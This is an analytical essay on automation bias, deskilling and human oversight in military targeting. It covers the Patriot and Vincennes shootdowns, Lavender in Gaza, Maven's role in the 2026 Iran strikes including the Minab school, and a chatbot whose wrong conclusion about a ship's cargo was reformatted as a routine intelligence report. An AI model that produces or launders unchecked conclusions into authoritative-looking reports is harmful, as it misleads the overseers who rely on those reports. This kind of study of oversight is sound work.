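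Drone crews watch their targets on screens from far away, yet in some ways they are psychologically closer to them than fighter pilots are. They may watch a person for a long time and then see what the strike did, while fighter pilots usually know little about their targets and leave quickly after an attack. According to the Clearinghouse for Military Family Readiness, drone pilots have levels of post-traumatic stress similar to those of fighter pilots.

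This counts against the simple argument that physical distance makes killing easy. It does not refute Cummings, because fighter pilots also kill from a distance, and distress after a strike is not a measure of how carefully someone decided beforehand. According to the review, much of the research also relies on self-reports, in which service members may play down their symptoms.

Watching people brings drone crews closer to them, but targeting software could take over the watching. An officer may then see coordinates, a label and a confidence score for a man whom a drone crew would have seen playing with his children. Decision-support systems may therefore create more moral distance than remotely piloted aircraft do, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

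In a 2024 essay, Johnson writes that people using human-like interfaces tend to feel less responsible and treat the machine as a scapegoat, but that a machine's human-like behaviour in combat might make the people who worked with it seem more responsible. Legal blame is a separate matter and may not match how responsible people feel or seem.

The Israeli experiments do not fit the argument about care well. Personnel were most averse to the algorithm when a strike would cause high collateral damage, which is when they would have had the most guilt to avoid. If they wanted to share the blame, they should have welcomed the algorithm's advice in those cases. Perhaps a human intelligence officer is better to share blame with. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people how responsible they felt and record how long they spent checking.

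Moral buffering happens at the moment of decision, so it is not yet a form of dependence. It would become one if officers grew unwilling to approve strikes that software had not proposed. This fear is reasonable, but officers with no wish to avoid guilt would behave the same way if a rule required a software check.

### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries that soldiers who rely on machines could lose their ability to make moral decisions. As Dobos and colleagues explain it, her argument starts from Aristotle's view that moral judgment is a skill. A soldier has to notice what matters in a situation, weigh it, reach a judgment and act on it. Skills fade without practice, and a machine that shortens or replaces these steps gives the soldier less practice. The soldier will eventually face a choice that the machine cannot help with, perhaps years after leaving the military.

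Nobody has tested the whole argument. Many skills do fade without practice, and the 747 study fits the idea that thinking skills are more fragile than manual ones. But refusing an unlawful order is very different from finding a radio beacon, and moral judgment may depend more on character and upbringing than on recent practice. People also exercise moral judgment constantly outside targeting, for example when they decide whether to report a friend.

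The premise about lost practice is also doubtful because many soldiers rarely or never decide whether to kill someone, with or without a machine, so they may have little practice to lose. The argument is strongest for people who make such decisions every day, such as targeting officers, and for juniors who would have learned by watching them.

Software could conceivably improve moral judgment too. Officers who use a display that marks a school beside the target may learn to look for schools themselves, or may rely on the display to find them. The result could depend on whether they have to search before the mark appears. Researchers could test whether the software improves judgment by giving officers difficult cases without it, before and after a year of using it, and giving the same cases to similar officers who had not used it.

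### When the organisation depends on the system

A unit can become dependent even if every member keeps their skills and distrusts the machine. Suppose a headquarters adopts targeting software and cuts its staff from 2,000 to 20, the ratio claimed for Maven. If the software fails, each of the 20 would have to do the work of 100 people. Vigilance and training would not make up for the missing staff, and recruiting replacements could take longer than the battle.

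Organisations can discourage practice without meaning to. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that airline pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear triggering flight-data monitoring alerts. The monitoring is meant for safety, but it leaves pilots less practised for when the autopilot disconnects. An air-defence unit that ranks its crews by speed could also discourage manual practice, since sorting tracks by hand would lower a crew's score.

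The best-known military example is navigation by the stars. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching the subject but brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The decision does not show how much worse officers who missed the course were at navigating, and a few hours of teaching may not have given later officers a skill they could use in a storm.

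Dependence can also make a system look better than it is. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI. After it was introduced, they found them in 25.3% of patients with AI and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the last two figures suggests that AI raised detection by about three percentage points, yet detection with AI was lower than it had been before, though that difference could be chance. An army could make the same mistake if it tests software by switching it off for a week. A unit that has lost its skills will do badly, and the army may conclude that the software is indispensable and cut manual training further.

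This route to dependence requires the fewest psychological assumptions, because units have to rely on the system once the people and procedures are gone. Data are missing on how many units have made such cuts and how they performed when the system failed.

### When losing a skill is worth it

Losing a skill is not in itself a sign of harm, since every tool replaces some skill. For example, few soldiers can shoe a horse, and armies are no worse off for it. Practice also takes hours that a crew could spend on something more useful.

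Suppose a crew sorts 80 of every 100 tracks correctly by hand. With software it sorts 95 correctly, but after several years of relying on the software, it can sort only 60 correctly by hand. If the software is down for 5 of every 100 tracks, the crew makes about 14 fewer errors on the other 95 and one more error on those 5. The crew is much better off with the software as long as all errors matter equally and the software fails at random.

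In war, the software may fail when errors do more harm, because an enemy who can jam it will do so on the night of the main attack, perhaps against every battery at once. Adopting the software becomes a bad trade if an error during those failures does more than about 14 times as much harm as an error at other times. It is not obvious that it does, since a crew that mistakes an airliner for a missile on an ordinary day also does terrible harm. The army could also adopt the software and pay for enough practice to keep the crew at 80.

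Relying on a system for a task is ordinary specialisation if the unit has a substitute. An artillery crew that can no longer calculate a trajectory on paper has little to worry about if it carries a second computer and a neighbouring battery can take over its targets. Dependence is harmful if the system can fail when the unit needs it most and nobody else can do the task or relearn it in time. Peacetime reliability figures are not enough to judge this risk, because they do not include an enemy's attempts to make the system fail.

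Crews need some skills even while the system works. A crew can use a satellite position without knowing how to navigate by the stars, but it cannot judge whether the system is right to label an aircraft "hostile" without knowing how an airliner climbs. A crew that loses this knowledge immediately supervises the system less well, and the loss may go unnoticed until a label is wrong.

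## Air-defence accidents: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although the ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries twice mistook a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing three airmen. The investigations give some support to the common view among writers on automation that the Patriot case shows too much trust in a machine, but very little to the view that the Vincennes case shows too little.

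### The British Tornado

Patriot crews were deployed in the war to stop ballistic missiles. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March, a crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, which had just begun its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The crew queried its transponder, got no reply and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

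The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The board of inquiry named eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. One was the software's rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile, which were so broad, to cover the many such missiles available worldwide, that a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

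The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder should have prevented the mistake by answering the battery's signal with a code that identified the aircraft as friendly. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not show in the cockpit. The battery could send Mode 4 queries, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. If the transponder had no power, those codes would probably not have helped, but the board thought their absence had made the accident more likely.

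The battery also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, referring to the battery's isolation from its headquarters rather than to the machine acting by itself.

The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised against generic threats, with little attention to Iraqi weapons or to recognising false alarms. The board found that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

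The crew checked for an IFF reply before firing, but this gave them little new evidence, because a missing reply was already one of the signs the software used to classify a target as a missile. The evidence most likely to contradict the classification was at battalion headquarters. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete description of the error, since even a more sceptical crew would have had little to check the classification against. They could have waited, but if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them.

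US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed procedures and the rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that officials blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's transponder. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. The British conclusion fits the evidence better, because a transponder can fail in any war and the other safeguards should have allowed for it.

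### The American F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White on 2 April 2003 as he flew his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the incident. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the supposed missile was heading for its position. Each report made the others more convincing, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile.

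John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's research on Patriot crews after the accidents, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference, which made the radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the software could stay in automatic mode but nothing would fire until someone had taken a second look. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile.

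These versions imply different psychological failures. In Central Command's summary, people believed a false track and decided to shoot. In Hawley's account, the officer in charge had not decided to shoot, and had either forgotten or never known which mode the batteries were in. That is a loss of situation awareness, and it could happen to someone who distrusted the software. The standby order was meant to give people more control, but it also made "ready" an order to fire.

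The official record on blame is also unclear. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair and a case of hindsight. Central Command's spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, which could mean the command had rejected the board's advice. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details.

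The agreement between the two batteries may have been much weaker evidence of a missile than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic-missile tracks. Suppose one radar shows a false missile once in 1,000 occasions. If two radars err independently, both will do so once in a million, and an operator who sees them agree has good reason to be confident. But if the same interference affects both, they will both show a false missile almost as often as one does, and the second report adds almost no evidence. In that case, the operators' growing confidence would have been reasonable but based on a wrong assumption about how the radars worked.

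After White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed them from combat, because units often have too little time to ask for permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Fortunately, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

### How the Army came to trust the automatic mode

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or returning jets to hit by mistake. Patriot works in lower and much more crowded airspace. Early studies found that its software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

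In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles moved too fast for people to control each step of the engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no friendly losses. Hawley says the war left the Army full of confidence in the system. The Army then gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Training concentrated on certifying crews for duty, and the Army's board of inquiry later criticised its "rote drills".

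Hawley also describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with hardly any points at which an operator could influence the software's processing before the system fired. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even with someone at the console.

Hawley's account is unusually valuable because he had warned the Army beforehand, so the warning can't be the product of hindsight. In a 1992 paper, he applied existing research on people and automation to air defence and argued against relying on the automatic mode. He says a senior specialist on the investigation told him twelve years later that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But a correct general warning does not establish the cause of a particular accident, and he could hardly have predicted a faulty transponder or a missing communications kit.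 Hawley also has an interest in showing that he was right.

A general who asked the Army Research Laboratory for help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, however, were paying attention. They noticed the symbol, queried it and fired within about a minute, as the Army had trained them to. Their error was closer to following wrong advice than to the lapses of vigilance studied in laboratory research on complacency.

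### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and certainly stopped eight. The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on a complex chain of failures and picked out three shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.
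- Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not share a common picture of the sky.
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software.

The board considered that last arrangement right for a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. To see why, suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile (an invented rate). Over 41,000 flights, it would produce about eight false alarms, alongside nine real missiles. Nearly half of all "missile" labels would be wrong, even though the software handled 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles during the same flights, fewer than 1% of the labels would have been wrong.

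Even with the same software, whether a crew should trust a label therefore depends on the war it is fighting. An individual operator could not easily have worked this out from a console. The best evidence that overtrust contributed to the accidents is that the Army had taught its crews a level of trust that suited a different war.

In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, formerly the Pentagon's head of operational testing, says that tests in the early 1990s had already found communications problems when air-defence systems were used to tell friend from foe. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the identification problem.

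In a third incident, a pilot, not Patriot's software, mistook a friendly target for an enemy. A Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot, believing it to be an enemy missile system, fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt.

| Possible cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Broad rules that fitted a descending jet | A false ballistic-missile track, according to Hawley |
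| Identification signal | No reply from a faulty transponder; Mode 1 codes not loaded | Role unclear; a track with no aircraft behind it could not have replied |
| Data links | Radio relay only, without the wider air picture | Links worked, and spread the error between batteries and command centre |
| Training | React quickly and trust the system | The same |
| Operating mode | The crew launched the missile; the British summary does not name the mode | Automatic, according to Hawley |

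The British board said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement of the Tornado, that waiting would probably have led the software to reclassify it, and that a wider air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Training therefore mattered, but so did equipment problems that a more sceptical crew could not have fixed. Data links could reduce the risk of error or add to it. The crew that fired on the Tornado knew too little of what other units knew, while those who fired on the F/A-18 took confidence from one another.

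### What happened aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence suggested that an attack might come that weekend. Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, tracking and weapons control. When Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on radar, the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles about four minutes after the aircraft appeared.

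The Navy's Fogarty report found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. According to *Machine Failing*, the system's altitude readings showed the aircraft climbing. Investigators and Congress blamed the error mainly on people under stress and on "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack unconsciously misreads or ignores information that does not fit.

In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues use the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew "rejected this output", citing the 2024 report on automation bias by Kahn and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. That report states more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". It cites a 2018 magazine article for this,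 not the Navy's inquiry, and a note mentions research that points to the design of the Aegis display.

The finding that Aegis's altitude data were accurate doesn't establish that anyone aboard the Vincennes saw the aircraft labelled "civilian". A climb doesn't identify an aircraft as civilian, because a fighter also climbs after take-off. Aegis can assign an identity automatically if the crew activate the rules for it, but the crew can also identify tracks by hand.

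The other weakness is that people can reject only information they have taken in. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for displaying this. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting that lasted a few hours.

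Captain Kristen Dotterway's later reconstruction suggests how a correct reading could have misled the crew. Vincennes had been following the airliner as track 4474, while another ship, USS Sides, had entered it as track 4131. Aegis seems to have merged the two tracks under 4131 and then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When someone on Vincennes asked about 4474, the answer they got was for the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

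If this happened, the people who reported a descent were repeating accurate machine output about the wrong aircraft. They had trusted the track number too much, which is nearly the opposite of algorithm aversion. Another explanation is that someone simply misread the shrinking distance to the aircraft as a falling altitude.

Scenario fulfilment comes closest to rejection, because it means that the crew had the evidence and failed to take it seriously. But the error does not depend on the evidence coming from a machine, since a crew convinced that it was under attack might have misheard a lookout in the same way. The Navy's investigation therefore supports the conclusion that accurate data were available and the crew reported the reverse, but not that they considered the machine's output and preferred their own judgement.

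*Machine Failing* argues that accidents begin with the way armed forces buy and develop software. Its criticism of the inquiry supports that thesis, but it is fair, because investigators who do not examine the designers are likely to find the cause among the operators. The 153-page Fogarty report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

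In their CSET report, Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army manages Patriot with how the Navy manages Aegis, a very similar system. Both have a mode in which they engage targets unless someone stops them. The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify an Aegis track, who can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias towards the system and the Navy's a bias towards the human, and conclude that neither is fail-safe.

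That conclusion is sound, but the contrast is less clear than it seems. The report illustrates the Navy's scepticism with a training manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. But the same manual says they must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. A ship's crew following that rule would probably have fired on the Tornado too. The manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show how the Navy had trained the crew of Vincennes by 1988.

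The systems' tasks differed as well. In 1984 the Army was as cautious about Patriot's automatic mode as the Navy later seemed to be about Aegis, but it changed its mind after Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews in 2003 were looking mainly for ballistic missiles, while the crew of Vincennes were fighting boats and watching for aircraft. The apparent difference in institutional culture may come partly from how much time each threat allows.

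These accidents also do not show which approach is safer, because nobody has published how many tracks each service handled per mistake. The Navy has had friendly-fire losses since then. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely.

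### Inferring psychology from an accident

Patriot fired on 11 targets in Iraq if the nine ballistic missiles and the two friendly aircraft are the full count. Crews could have produced this record by firing at everything the software labelled a missile, or by examining every label carefully but having bad evidence in two cases. An investigator would need to know how many tracks Patriot labelled as missiles that crews did not fire on. Dozens of such tracks would mean that the crews were exercising judgment and it failed twice, while none would suggest that Hawley was right to describe the human presence as nominal.

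In these accidents, trained crews with lives at stake followed a wrong label, so the behaviour is not limited to volunteers in a quiet room. The experiments on targeting advice could not show this, and they also left out hazards that were present in the accidents. The cadets who classified aircraft had the picture in front of them, no aircraft's track number was reused, and no participant had to remember whether "ready" meant "fire".

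But the more of these hazards an accident involves, the harder it is to tell why the operator acted. The British board knew how the software would have responded to the Tornado's next movements, so it could say that holding fire would probably have saved the aircraft. It had no such basis for determining whether the crew fired because they trusted the label, because they feared for their lives or because the drill required it. Each motive would have led to the same visible action, and all three may have applied to a crew trained to trust the system and engage early.

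The Army's own research began as the Patriot Vigilance Project, which set out to examine operators' discipline and alertness. According to *Machine Failing*, the researchers ended up reviewing 20 years of Patriot's development and warned against placing too much of the blame on the operators.

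## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran

The public has no account of the targeting software that Israel has used in Gaza, or that the United States used against Iran in 2026, comparable to the official inquiries into the Patriot and Vincennes accidents. Those inquiries established what the crews fired at and much of what their equipment had recorded. Most of the detail about the newer software comes from journalists, who rely largely on unnamed sources. Those sources describe people approving machine-proposed targets very quickly. This could be because officers trusted the machine too much, or because their commanders wanted speed and never asked for a careful check.

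### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets, according to Progressive Hub's reprint, *Israel is using AI to direct its bombing terror campaign*.

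According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they matched. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and the list held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The dataset included some Palestinian civil defence workers, which could have led the program to mistake rescue workers for militants.

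Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that Lavender was right only 90% of the time. The 10% error rate must apply to the 37,000 people on the program's list. If it applied to everyone the program scored, in a territory of about two million people, Lavender would have made some 200,000 mistakes, more than five times the length of the list. On that reading, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly, whether or not the army attacked them.

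The officers said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024) reports that one officer described the human role as a "rubber stamp". Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said the check took "just a few seconds".

The Israeli army disputes part of this. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it has confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but maintains that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) notes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. The claims about the list, the error rate and the 20 seconds all come from the unnamed officers. Fortune could not verify these claims, and articles that repeat the figures from the same investigation do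 not confirm them. The army's position is compatible with much of the officers' account, since they agree that a person gave the final approval, after about 20 seconds.

What an officer checks matters at least as much as how long the check takes. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were women. Confirming that each target is male would remove 370 names and leave 3,330 errors, so the error rate would fall from 10% to about 9%. Spending 20 minutes on the same check would not lower it further. To catch the remaining errors, someone would have to examine why the program had marked each man.

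According to the investigation, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the program's reasons or the raw intelligence. If that is accurate, automation bias is a poor description of the officers' behavior, because the policy they worked under had already dropped that check. Their commanders had in effect accepted that about one name in ten would be wrong. According to Fortune's summary, the officers also said their checks were short because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance.

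The investigation also quotes an author who hoped such technology would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. People who see approval as a bottleneck will regard shorter checks as a success.

This explanation depends on the word of officers who had reason to pass the blame upwards. Policy and deference can also coexist, since an officer who distrusted Lavender could presumably have checked more than the rules required. Participants in the Israeli experiment were averse to software, which suggests that deference may not come naturally to such officers, but nobody had given the participants standing approval to accept a whole list.

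### Maven on the first day of the Iran war

American and Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets and the Maven Smart System generated hundreds of strike coordinates, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which credits The Washington Post. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) counts over 2,000 targets in six days. If both figures are right, the pace fell after the first day to about 200 targets a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said the attack was twice the scale of "shock and awe" in Iraq in 2003.

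Accounts differ on how much of the targeting came from software. NDTV credits Maven with more than 1,000 strike options on the first day, while Military Times reports hundreds of coordinates. Neither figure shows how many of the sites were new to the planners. An air force can locate a naval base without AI and list it as a target long before a war.

Palantir built Maven under a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract. According to Military Times, the system merges satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals, then classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike packages. Anthropic's Claude, embedded in the system, ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. In the four-stage model of automation, these functions cover gathering information, analysing it and much of choosing what action to take.

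Drafting the justification for a strike may be the most delicate function. Legal review ought to be an independent check on a target, but a lawyer who starts from a finished argument for the strike has to think of the objections without help.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) treats Claude as one part of a much larger system. It cites a 2025 book on AI and war in which Anthony King complains that writers fixate on the technology and ignore the organisation around it. Central Command publicly presents the technology as an aid to people, and its spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster".

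Some of the extra speed comes from faster office work. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May that his troops had used AI "bots" during the war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower "secret" level within seconds, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). The intelligence was then easier to share with drone operators, but lowering a classification usually means removing details about the source, which an operator may need to judge how reliable the intelligence is.

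### The school in Minab

On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its compound. Military Times reports that Amnesty International compared satellite images and concluded that the wall separating the school from the installation was built between 2013 and 2016. The school had a website and was active on social media.

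Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike range from 156 to at least 168. The prosecutor in Minab gave 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (DeCamp, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, 2026). A UN mission reported 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Military Times gives at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials.

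Satellite images and public web pages document the school's existence and location, but the explanation of the strike comes mostly from leaks. In March, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that nobody had updated to show the school. Former military officials told Semafor they blamed humans rather than AI, because people had maintained the outdated data in Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times much the same, though he had no inside knowledge of the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a Los Angeles Times report that the military had missed a note identifying one site as a school, which would mean it already had the correct information.

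According to later leaks, AI played a larger role in the Iran school strike. Pentagon investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to it, according to the Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes.

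Mehr News' *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب*, an Iranian retelling of Bloomberg's investigation, also reports that there was too little time to confirm targets. It adds that Central Command had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that nobody on the team had reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Mehr is hardly neutral on this subject, but the American congressman Thomas Massie, a Republican, has also accused Hegseth, in an impeachment resolution that DeCamp quotes, of dismantling the Pentagon's arrangements for reducing civilian harm.

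Stale data and over-reliance could easily be parts of the same mistake, in which people failed to update a record, the software passed it on as a target, and people accepted the target without rechecking it. Military Times cites Pentagon data that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, but a system that identified every object correctly could still have recommended the school if its records listed the building as military.

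The term "over-reliance" would apply if someone had the time and means to check the site again but did not because it was already on Maven's list. Recent imagery showed the wall and anyone could find the school online, so the means existed. It is still unknown whether anyone had the time to check or was responsible for doing so.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. That decline began well before Maven existed, but a headquarters with few trained targeting officers would rely more on Maven and be worse at checking it.

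Investigators opened an inquiry into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). That month, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified it. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

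By October, officials were telling Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. A bill in the House would require the final report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days would not begin while the investigation officially remained open.

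DeCamp writes that the administration has not admitted that the United States carried out the strike, although Bloomberg found that Pentagon personnel knew within hours. President Trump told reporters in June, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. David Petraeus, a retired general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since Maven is a decision-support system, but that person may have known only what Maven displayed about the site.

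In September, Bloomberg reported that Palantir had upgraded Maven. According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), the upgrades should make the system review its underlying intelligence again before it recommends a target. This could prevent a similar strike if Maven compares old records with new imagery, but merely rereading the records will achieve little. Officers who know that Maven now checks its own data may also feel less need to check it themselves.

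### A false report about a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported another incident from the Iran war in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN article published on 18 September 2026 and based on four unnamed sources. In spring 2026, an intelligence report had circulated in the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East that was supposedly carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

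According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo. The analyst used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, then sent it out. Two sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air, and one source said the report "almost started a war". Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and found the error.

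The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, where the intelligence on the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN, so the account is neither officially confirmed nor denied. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning that the chatbot made up the cargo. The published facts are equally consistent with the chatbot misreading an ambiguous manifest. The article also reports, citing CNN's sources, that similar errors had happened before.

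Keating sees the analyst's report as an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although nobody has disclosed what the analyst did to check the answer. It is not true of the commanders, who trusted what looked like a colleague's work and did not know they were relying on a machine. The second use of AI had put the chatbot's conclusion into the usual format, so readers had no reason to treat it differently from any other report. A warning about the limits of AI would not have helped them, because they did not know they were reading its output.

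Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always passed on data without asking where it came from. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and they have no common standard for verifying what the tools produce.

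Human review worked in this case, though very late. The officials who looked again had one operation to consider, and the risks of being wrong were obvious. On the first day of the war, anyone reviewing the Minab site may have had a thousand other targets to consider.

### How long a careful check takes

At 20 seconds each, one person can review 1,000 targets in about 5.6 hours. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take about 333 hours, or one day for 42 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small staff for an armed force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. A high tempo therefore does not force reviewers to check each target in seconds, because the military decides how many reviewers to assign and whether to delay strikes until they finish.

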